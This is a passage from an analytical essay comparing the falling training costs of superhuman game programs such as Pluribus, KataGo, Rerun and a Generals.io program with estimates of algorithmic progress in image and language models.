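The company figures measure spending and the others measure hours, so small differences between them mean little. MiniMax's share drops to about 12% without its video models, whose training cost is especially uncertain. The Generals.io total leaves out earlier versions of the program, so the true share is probably lower. Still, in all five cases development took 3 to 10 times as much computing as the final training.

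Salaries can outweigh computing costs. Suppose each poker project employed two people for two years at $100,000 a year. That would add $400,000 to each project, raising the totals from $70,000 and $144 to $470,000 and $400,144, a ratio of about 1.2. Cheaper computing therefore matters much less to someone who must pay a team to write the code than to someone who already has it.

Testing a program against people costs money too. Pluribus's opponents in its main match shared $50,000, about 350 times the price of training the program.

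### Moving computing between training and play

A program can make up for less training by searching more during play. Researchers have measured how much extra search is needed to do this in Hex, a board game in which two players take turns placing pieces and the first to connect their two sides of the board wins.

Jones (*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, 2021) trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots during training and tested snapshots from the largest board with searches of 1 to 512 positions per move. At equal strength, each tenfold increase in training computing cut the computing needed during play about 15-fold, until the search reached a single position.

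A developer could train a Hex program with a tenth of the computing power, let it search 15 times as many positions when it plays, and report a tenfold fall in training cost. Splitting that fall between hardware and algorithms would attribute all of it to algorithms, even though the algorithm had not changed.

The cheaper choice depends on how many games the program will play:

total computing = training + number of games × computing per game

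Jones found that a network needing about 500,000 operations per position can play perfectly on the 9-by-9 board. Based on the fitted curves, this takes roughly 20,000 trillion operations of training, with searches of 64 positions. Applying the exchange rate from that point gives two programs of equal strength. The table assumes both use this network and make 30 moves a game.

| | Light training | Heavy training |
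|---|---|---|
| Positions searched per move | 425 | 28 |
| Training (trillion operations) | 4,000 | 40,000 |
| Play, 1,000 games | 6 | 0.4 |
| Total for 1,000 games | 4,000 | 40,000 |
| Play, 100 million games | 640,000 | 42,000 |
| Total for 100 million games | 640,000 | 82,000 |

The lightly trained program costs a tenth as much as the heavily trained one for 1,000 games, but about eight times as much for 100 million. Their costs are equal at around 6 million games.

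At this exchange rate, 1% more training cuts the computing needed during play by about 1.18%, since 10 to the power 1.18 is about 15. Total computing is therefore lowest when training uses 1.18 times as much as all the games together. The heavily trained program is close to that ratio at 100 million games.

The result surprised Jones, who had thought computing during play was much cheaper than computing during training and had not expected one to replace the other so easily. Jones's later explanation is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to prepare for all of them. The exchange rate may differ in other games. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that strength grows similarly with training computing in Connect Four and Pentago, but it cites only Jones on the trade between training and play.

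In poker, counting the computation used during play reduces Pluribus's advantage over Libratus but doesn't reverse it. Libratus used about 25 core hours a hand and Pluribus about 9 core minutes. After some 80,000 hands, Pluribus would have used more computation for play than for training. If each program played a million hands, training and play together would take 31 million core hours for Libratus and 168,000 for Pluribus, a ratio of 185 instead of the 480 for training alone.

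### Accounting shares and causal shares

The hardware and algorithmic shares are accounting shares, which divide the fall in cost between a lower price for computing and a smaller amount of computing used. A causal share would measure how much less the cost would have fallen if either hardware prices or algorithms had never changed. The two kinds of share can differ widely because researchers use computing to find better algorithms. If computing had been scarcer, they might have run fewer experiments and missed the cheaper method.

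Pluribus's history fits this objection. The experiments and evaluation for Libratus used enough core hours to compute more than 1,000 Pluribus blueprints, and most of Pluribus's code is older code from Sandholm's laboratory. Brown told the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center, "I don't think anybody thought it would be that cheap." This suggests that the low price was an unplanned result of well-resourced research.

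OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2, is a more direct case. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how it beat the world champions after ten months of training. Its developers changed the network, the settings and the parts of the game it could handle more than twenty times, adapting the existing program each time instead of starting again, and many other attempts to do this failed.

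OpenAI then trained a new program, Rerun, from scratch with the final design. Rerun won over 98% of its games against OpenAI Five after using about a fifth as much computing, 150 petaflop/s-days compared with 770. One petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion operations a second for a day. Both totals cover only the chips that adjusted the network, not the machines that played the games. The accounting attributes this fivefold fall to algorithms, but Berner and colleagues say that Rerun would have been impossible without the lessons of the first run.

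A hypothetical calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 3 to the 500-fold fall in Stratego, or 18% of the fall on a logarithmic scale. If it also made possible the experiments behind a third of the algorithmic gain, its causal share would be 18% plus a third of the remaining 82%, or 45%. The third is an assumption, and nobody has measured the real fraction. Some gains may also have needed both cheaper chips and a new idea, as with the chess programs that benefited most from fast machines, and there is no natural way to divide these gains between the two.

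The accounting share is still useful for estimating what a later builder would spend on a copy. Someone with OpenAI's final code and settings could train Rerun without repeating the ten months before it. Denain and Wu similarly expect final training to take up a larger share of computing at AI companies behind the leaders, because those companies can learn what works and skip many experiments. MiniMax fits this pattern but Z.ai doesn't, so the evidence from these two companies is weak.

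Copying a system also costs more than its training price if the code is secret. Brown and Sandholm published an outline of Pluribus's main algorithms but withheld the code because people play poker for money. Someone copying Pluribus would pay $144 for computing and far more for programming. Straka and colleagues released their training code, so their training price is closer to the full cost of a copy.

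### How much experiments depend on computing

The best evidence on how experiments drive algorithmic progress comes from language models. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated the computing used to develop 36 training techniques found in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Nine needed almost no computing to test, often because they performed the same mathematics more efficiently. For the rest, the computing used in experiments grew about 2.5-fold a year.

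Barnett puts the growth in computing per dollar at about 1.3-fold a year, which on a logarithmic scale accounts for 28% of the growth in experiments. Bigger budgets must explain most of the remainder, which weakens the causal objection as an argument about hardware prices. Public funding likewise paid for the supercomputer on which Libratus's developers had an allocation.

Some of the most valuable ideas also needed little computing to develop. Barnett estimates that the experiments in the paper that introduced the Transformer took 4 × 10^19 operations on one machine with eight P100 chips, or about five and a half days at full speed. Yet switching to the Transformer brought by far the largest gain in training efficiency that Gundlach and colleagues found.

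Barnett also asked which of the 36 techniques researchers could have developed with limited computing. About half would have fit under a cap equal to the computing used to train GPT-2, a 2019 language model, or under a cap of eight H100 chips. Barnett concludes that caps alone would probably not slow progress dramatically. The estimates cover only published experiments, leaving out failed attempts, earlier research and much of the later large-scale testing, so some techniques counted as fitting under a cap may have needed more computing than it allowed. Some of those counted as exceeding a cap might have fit if researchers had used their computing more carefully.

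Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, examined whether researchers' work can replace computing. They used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to estimate the elasticity of substitution, which measures how strongly companies shift from staff to computing when computing becomes cheaper relative to wages. A value above 1 means one can largely replace the other, while a value near 0 means research needs both in nearly fixed proportions.

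The simpler model gives an estimate of 2.58. A second model, which assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest current models, gives −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The two models therefore support opposite conclusions about whether a shortage of computing would hold back research. Both also assume that every company kept the same ratio of research to training computing for a decade, which is doubtful given how much that ratio differs in Denain and Wu's estimates.

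*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists computing power for experiments as a possible bottleneck, depending on how well other inputs can replace it. Cheaper hardware probably caused more of the fall in cost than its accounting share, but the evidence doesn't support a particular figure, especially for games.

### Which programs people compare

Pluribus and Ataraxos attracted attention partly because they were cheap. A game's second superhuman program would get little attention if it cost as much to train as the first, so a list of famous cases overstates the typical fall in cost.

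Choosing games because their costs fell a lot makes hardware look less important than it usually is, and the effect can be large. In a hypothetical set of 20 games, the typical fall is tenfold and about two-thirds of the falls lie between 2-fold and 50-fold. If the falls follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the largest will be around 200-fold. If the price of computing halved in every game, hardware's share would be 30% in the typical game but only 13% in the game with the largest fall.

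The choice of starting point adds to this, because developers of a first superhuman program want to prove it can be done, often with a large budget and little time to remove waste. Rerun's fivefold reduction shows how much ordinary tidying up can save, even with the same basic learning method. On a logarithmic scale, a factor of 5 would account for 26% of a 500-fold fall. In Go, bug fixes, better settings and small optimisations made KataGo about three times cheaper in four months.

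Savings from removing obvious waste belong in the algorithmic share, but a forecaster shouldn't expect them to repeat at the same rate. Once developers have removed that waste, further improvements have to come from other sources.

### Generals.io had no expensive predecessor

In 2026, Straka and colleagues trained a superhuman program for the online strategy game Generals.io in seven days on four H200 GPUs. The training would cost about $1,840 at the October 2026 rate for H100s, and somewhat more on the newer H200s. There was no earlier superhuman program for the game, so this low price is not evidence that costs fell.

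There is good evidence that the program is strong. It beat the two highest-rated human players, ranked first in all ten weekly standings during two months of public play, and won 82.5% of 1,147 rated games. The strongest earlier learning program had reached only the top 25, so even its training cost would not show how much superhuman play costs with older methods.

The new program was cheap to train partly because of its method and partly because Generals.io is simple enough for a program to learn on a single GPU. Its network has about 15 million parameters (adjustable numbers), compared with 159 million for OpenAI Five, which plays Dota 2. Its self-play games last about 730 turns, while a Dota 2 game involves around 20,000 decisions. The ratio of the two programs' training costs would therefore mostly reflect the difference between the games.

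The program was also cheap to run. It played on a laptop without a GPU and typically took 32 milliseconds to choose a move. A superhuman program can therefore be cheap to train and run without anyone knowing whether the price has fallen.

### What a better study would report

A better study would choose one level of strength and report how much computing each program had used when it first reached that level. Developers could measure this by saving copies of each program throughout training, as Jones did, and playing them against the same opponents. They would also need to keep old programs working. DeepNash's code no longer runs, so nobody can find out when Ataraxos overtook it.

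Readers could compare the two programs' costs item by item if the bills for each listed final training, failed runs, tuning, testing, play and staff time separately. Straka and colleagues come close to this for computing, since their paper gives the number of runs, the chips and the GPU hours for each experiment.

Running both programs on the same machine would separate the effect of better software from that of better hardware. Straka and colleagues did this for their game simulator. On the same 64-thread server, the new simulator was 78 times as fast as the old one. Running the new simulator on an H200 GPU made it about 4,900 times as fast as the old one on the server (an earlier version of the work reported a speedup of 10,000). Attributing the entire 4,900-fold speedup to software would have overstated the software's contribution more than 60-fold.

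Ablations would show which changes saved computing, but they need to test changes together as well as separately. Gundlach and colleagues found that multiplying the gains from individual techniques predicted a 21.7-fold saving over an older type of language model, but the saving was only 7.9-fold when the techniques were combined. The 9.1-fold speedup for KataGo could be too high for the same reason.

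The length of an ablation also affects its result. In Generals.io, a program given extra rewards for gaining land and armies was 150 Elo points ahead of a version without them after a day of training, but only about 90 ahead after two. Repeating the runs is just as important, because two of the four pairs of runs were level after two days, while the other two still showed large gains.

Most of this testing would now be affordable for poker. Training a hundred versions of Pluribus's blueprint would cost about $14,400 at the 2019 rate, and matches between programs need no prize money. The code is not public, so either Brown and Sandholm would have to run the tests or someone else would have to rebuild the program first.

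## Whether the game results hold for other AI systems

Yearly rates of progress from games are a poor guide to other AI systems. They range from about 1.2-fold to 16,000-fold a year, depending on which two programs are compared, while most estimates for image recognition and language models lie between 1.6-fold and 10-fold. A few patterns from games recur elsewhere, such as most of the savings coming from a handful of changes.

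### Yearly rates from two data points

If a program needs F times less computing than one from n years earlier, the computing needed fell by an average factor of the nth root of F per year. The table gives this yearly factor for the game programs, excluding the effect of cheaper hardware.

| Comparison | Saving in computing | Years apart | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fritz to Stockfish 8 (play, at the 1995 champion's level) | 50× | 21 | 1.2× |
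| KataGo's June 2019 run to its next run | 1.5–2× | 0.5 | 2–4× |
| DeepNash to Ataraxos | 80–170× | 3 | 4–6× |
| AlphaZero to KataGo | 30× | 1.5 | 10× |
| Libratus to Pluribus (blueprints) | 480× | 2.5 | 12× |
| Baby Tartanian8 to Modicum | 2,900× | 2 | 54× |
| ELF to KataGo | 50× | 0.5 | 2,500× |
| OpenAI Five to Rerun | 5× | 0.17 | 16,000× |

The shortest gaps between systems produce the most extreme annual rates. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) puts OpenAI Five and Rerun two months apart, which gives a 16,000-fold efficiency gain a year. Counting the ten months of training and redesign that made Rerun possible would lower that to 7-fold a year. Hernandez and Brown warn that the gains in Go and Dota 2 came from single research groups over short periods, so they don't compare directly with the progress of a whole field.

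Even the poker rate depends heavily on the dates. It would be 22-fold a year if Libratus and Pluribus were two years apart, and 8-fold if they were three years apart. Extending a rate of 12-fold a year forward implies, absurdly, that one processor core could have trained a program like Pluribus in less than two seconds by July 2026.

### Image recognition

Hernandez and Brown retrained image-recognition networks published over seven years and counted the operations each one needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the wave of interest in neural networks. The lowest count fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year.

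Most of that reduction in compute came from sample efficiency. The best network needed 22 times fewer passes through the training images than AlexNet, and each pass took half as many operations. On a logarithmic scale, the fewer passes account for 82% of the reduction, somewhat more than sample efficiency's share in Stratego.

As in Go, the baseline may have used more computation than it needed. AlexNet came within half a percent of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes. If its developers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold.

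If prices followed their long-run trend, computing became about 7 times cheaper over the same seven years. Cheaper hardware would then account for 34% of the fall in training cost, a much larger share than in poker.

Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a statistical model to the published results of more than 100 vision networks. They estimate that the computing needed to reach a given accuracy halves every nine months, a 2.5-fold reduction each year (95% interval 1.4 to 8). They say this exceeds the earlier figure because AlexNet's accuracy is an easy target and because retraining old networks with modern software makes them look more efficient than they were. They calculate a halving time of 7.7 months for a target of 60% accuracy and 0.67 months for 88%.

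### Language models

The best-known estimate for language models comes from a 2024 study of pretraining by Ho and colleagues. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports that the study used 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computing needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold reduction each year. Ho and Besiroglu write in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that better algorithms still mattered less over that decade than the growth in computing.

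Ho has since become less sure of the figure. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, 2026), Ho gives a 95% interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year, based on updated data. The earlier study also assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. If the developers with the best methods also used the most computing, the analysis can fail to separate the effects of the two, and Ho cites a critic's estimate that true progress could be up to nine times slower.

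### What falling language-model prices measure

*The Price of Progress* measures the price of running a language model on a fixed set of questions, rather than the cost of training it. Gundlach and colleagues collected archived prices from April 2024 to October 2025. Companies charge by the token, a short piece of text, so the researchers multiplied each price by the number of tokens the model had used on the questions. The token count matters because newer models often cost less per token but generate far more tokens.

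The researchers then dropped any model that an earlier one had beaten on both price and score. To the rest, they fitted

ln(price) = a + b × ln(score / (1 − score)) − g × years

The score term accounts for better models costing more, and e^g is the factor by which the price at a fixed score falls each year. For open models, which anyone can download and run, this factor is also divided by 1.43 to remove the effect of cheaper hardware. The ranges in the table are 90% intervals.

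| Test | All models | Open models | Open models, hardware removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science | 5.3× (2.4–11.5) | 4.6× (2.2–9.6) | 3.2× |
| Competition mathematics | 11.7× (5.3–25.9) | 4.7× (1.9–11.3) | 3.3× |
| Software engineering | 4.7× (0.7–32) | | |

The software result rests on 13 data points and is compatible with prices having risen.

Using open models is meant to remove the effect of changing profit margins. If a company charges far more for an open model than it costs to run, a rival can offer the same model for less, so competition should keep prices close to the cost of the GPUs. Only the owner sets a closed model's price, so the faster price drop for closed models in mathematics may partly reflect shrinking margins.

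The method only requires that margins on open models stayed constant, but the paper has no data on them. Suppose sellers charged twice their costs at the start and 1.2 times their costs 18 months later. Shrinking margins alone would have cut prices by a factor of 1.4 a year, and the algorithmic factor would be 2.3 instead of 3.2.

A bigger weakness is that the threefold rate covers only the best-value models. Across all open models, the price of a given science score fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than the hardware adjustment alone. Gundlach and colleagues argue that developers of the other models were pursuing different goals, such as speed. That is reasonable, but the threefold rate still describes only the models that led on value, much as a list of record-breaking game programs describes only the leading programs.

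The result is also weak evidence about training costs. Developers can spend more on training to make a model cheaper to run, as Jones found in Hex, and the price data would show only the lower running cost. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that cutting running costs tenfold requires 10 to 100 times as much training.

### Gains that grow with scale

Two changes account for most of the efficiency gain that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, and the benefit of both grows with the amount of computing. The mathematics of the larger one, the switch to the Transformer, is simple. Suppose a model's error, above some minimum, falls as C^(−a) for the old network and C^(−b) for the new one, where C is computing and b is larger than a. To match the new network, the old one needs more computing by a factor proportional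 to

C^(b/a − 1)

where C is what the new network used. The advantage therefore keeps growing as budgets grow, without any further invention. Ho quotes measured advantages of 6.3-fold at 10^15 operations and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16, so each tenfold increase in computing multiplied the advantage by about 2.6.

The yearly rate depends on the network chosen as the baseline. The paper follows a modern Transformer design as its training budget grows. The design's efficiency improves by about 63% a year relative to the pre-Transformer network, but not at all relative to a plain Transformer, over which its advantage is always twofold. For a small developer using 10^16 operations, the paper estimates a decade of algorithmic progress at perhaps 20-fold, less than the 32-fold it assumes for hardware.

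Ho objects that the paper's experiments used at most 10^18 operations, while its conclusions concern training runs more than 10,000 times as large.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) looked for the same effect in the benchmark scores of released models. It found no statistically significant change since late 2022 in how much extra computing raises scores. This is consistent with the Transformer result, because nearly all language models were already Transformers by then. There is no clear sign of a second such change, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule one out.

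### Byrnes on what counts as an algorithm

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, argues that the usual rates of algorithmic progress lump together different kinds of improvement. Byrnes thinks that, apart from the Transformer and finding the right settings for it, better learning algorithms have increased training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. Other gains came from better data, methods for handling longer texts, and tuning software to particular chips. The gains from tuning are limited because no chip can run at more than 100% of its capacity.

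As a check, Byrnes breaks down a fall in training cost similar to those in the game cases. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on computing to train GPT-2 in 2019. Seven years later, the programmer Andrej Karpathy's nanochat cost $73 to train, about 600 times less, and matched GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests.

| Source of the saving | Factor | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Better data | 8 | 33% |
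| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 28% |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 | 25% |
| Software tuning | 2.5 | 14% |
| Total | 600 | 100% |

Only the total fall and the hardware trend come from data. Byrnes, who has never trained a language model, offers the other factors as a plausible guess. Still, the total fall is close to the 500-fold fall in Stratego, and hardware accounts for a similar share of both.

Gundlach's *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* breaks down an earlier fall in training cost, from about $50,000 for GPT-2 to $672 for a copy that Karpathy trained in 2024. It attributes a factor of 10 to hardware, which would be 53% of the total fall on a log scale. But the calculation uses 1,979 trillion operations a second for an H100, twice the chip's standard 16-bit speed. At the standard speed, the hardware factor is about 5.5 and its share is 40%.

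Byrnes attributes the fall in the price of running models mainly to distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a larger one. A commenter replied that inventing distillation should bring a single gain, after which small and large models would improve at the same rate. Byrnes answered that a small model of fixed size still gets better when the larger model it learns from does. That answer is persuasive, but it means the cheap model depends on someone else's expensive one, just as KataGo's March 2026 network depended on games that volunteers had paid to generate.

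Other commenters thought Byrnes had underestimated algorithmic progress. One listed dozens of recent techniques that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* had not tested, including the optimizer Muon, which the commenter credited with a twofold gain. The paper only covers progress up to 2023, so this is a fair objection to using it for later years. In response to comments, Byrnes raised the estimate for learning algorithms from 3–5-fold to 10-fold.

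The hardest objection to settle concerns data. A commenter pointed out that AlphaGo Zero also improved by learning from better data, but a better algorithm had produced that data through self-play. Language models increasingly learn from text that other models wrote, so data and algorithms are becoming harder to separate there too.

### Estimates from late 2025 and 2026

Beren Millidge, in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, objected to using "algorithmic progress" for all progress that computing doesn't explain. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested whether data explains most of that progress by training small models with different combinations of training methods and public text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025. Newer data cut the computing needed 12-fold, and newer methods cut it 3.7-fold.

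Multiplying the gains from newer data and newer methods gives a 44-fold reduction in computing, but models that used the newest of both needed only about 15 times less, or 1.57 times less each year. Measurements on small models may also overstate the value of data. Patel and Han suggest that small models have little capacity to spare for poor text, while large ones can learn from almost anything.

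Gundlach's post analyses a game-like competition in which contestants have raced since 2024 to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy on eight H100s, all using the same text. They have cut the computing needed about 30-fold. Because the starting program copied GPT-2's design, Gundlach spreads this gain over the seven years since GPT-2 and gets a 1.6-fold improvement a year. Over the roughly two years of the competition, the same gain would be more than 5-fold a year.

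Studies of released models give much higher figures. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many tests on a single scale to compare models that took different tests. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, fits a line through the models that reached each level of ability with the least training compute so far. A commenter on the LessWrong version thought 60-fold was too high and the usual threefold figure too low.

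| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly factor | Reported range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Pretraining, small models | 1.57× | 1.49–1.65× |
| Gundlach | Training contest, fixed text | 1.6× | |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | Weighted average of four estimates | 2.5× | 1.5–7.5× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Mostly pretraining, released models | 6× | 2–50× |
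| Ho, for Epoch AI | All training, personal best guess | 10× | 2–50× |
| MIRI | Mostly pretraining, released models | 60× | |

The low figures come from controlled experiments on small models, which miss gains that appear only at scale. The high ones come from finished products, whose developers may have used distillation without counting the computing used to train the teacher model. Ho gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 3% of the teacher's training computing. For a large developer building a leading model from scratch, a figure between the two extremes is more believable.

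### Why games may mislead

Game programs have exact rules, unlimited practice, fast simulators and a clear test of success. Few other systems have all four.

Self-play turns computing into new training data, so the computing bill covers nearly everything a game-playing program learns from. Language models, however, start from text that people wrote. Patel and Han note that most of the collections they tested are selections from the same scrape of the web, and selection can improve a fixed stock of text only so far. Ho reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, a cost that training prices based on computing omit.

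A fast simulator can bring a large one-time saving, as it did for Ataraxos and the Generals.io program. Developers have no such simulator for a clinical trial or a customer's reaction to a product, so they have to wait for the real results.

Winning is the goal of a game, whereas a benchmark score is an indirect measure of how well a model does useful work. Ho warns that developers can tune a model to do well on tests without making it equally good at other tasks. A falling price for a benchmark score may therefore overstate progress in a way that a falling price for beating a champion does not.

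Game results can also understate algorithmic progress. Hernandez and Brown argue that the largest reductions in computing often come before anyone succeeds at a task. They suggest that scaling up an older game-playing method to match AlphaGo could have taken 1,000 times as much computing or more. Measurements that start with the first successful program miss that gain, in games and elsewhere.

An algorithm's advantage can also grow or shrink with scale. The Transformer's advantage grows with the computing available, while KataGo's saving over Leela Zero shrank as the programs got stronger. A forecast based only on the Go result would therefore have been wrong about language models.

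### What may carry over

The game results are most relevant to the parts of language-model training that resemble games. One such part is reinforcement learning, which developers use after pretraining. The model practises tasks and learns from the results, often in mathematics or programming, where a computer can check the answer. Patel and Han say that many of the gains of the past two years came from this stage. Developers publish so little about the computing it uses that Ho could not find a reliable trend to compare with games.

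The trade-off between training and play has a close counterpart in models that reason at length before answering. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an estimate that such models gained as much as they would have from a tenfold increase in pretraining, but at a much higher cost per answer. Modicum similarly used search to make up for a cheap blueprint.

Hernandez and Brown suspected that heavily researched tasks, including games, would improve at similar rates, but they were not confident. A fairer test compares progress with research effort instead of time. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* collects estimates of the return on research effort, where a return of 1 means that doubling all the research done so far doubles efficiency.

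| Field | Return to research | 95% interval | Efficiency gain from doubling research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 1.8× |
| Image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 2.4× |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 3.7× |

Chess comes last, the opposite of what Pluribus's low price might suggest, though the intervals overlap, so the ranking is uncertain. The paper estimates that research staff at leading AI companies have grown about 2.4-fold a year. If total research grows at that pace, a forecast based on the chess figure would have efficiency doubling each year, while one based on the language-model figure would have a fivefold gain.
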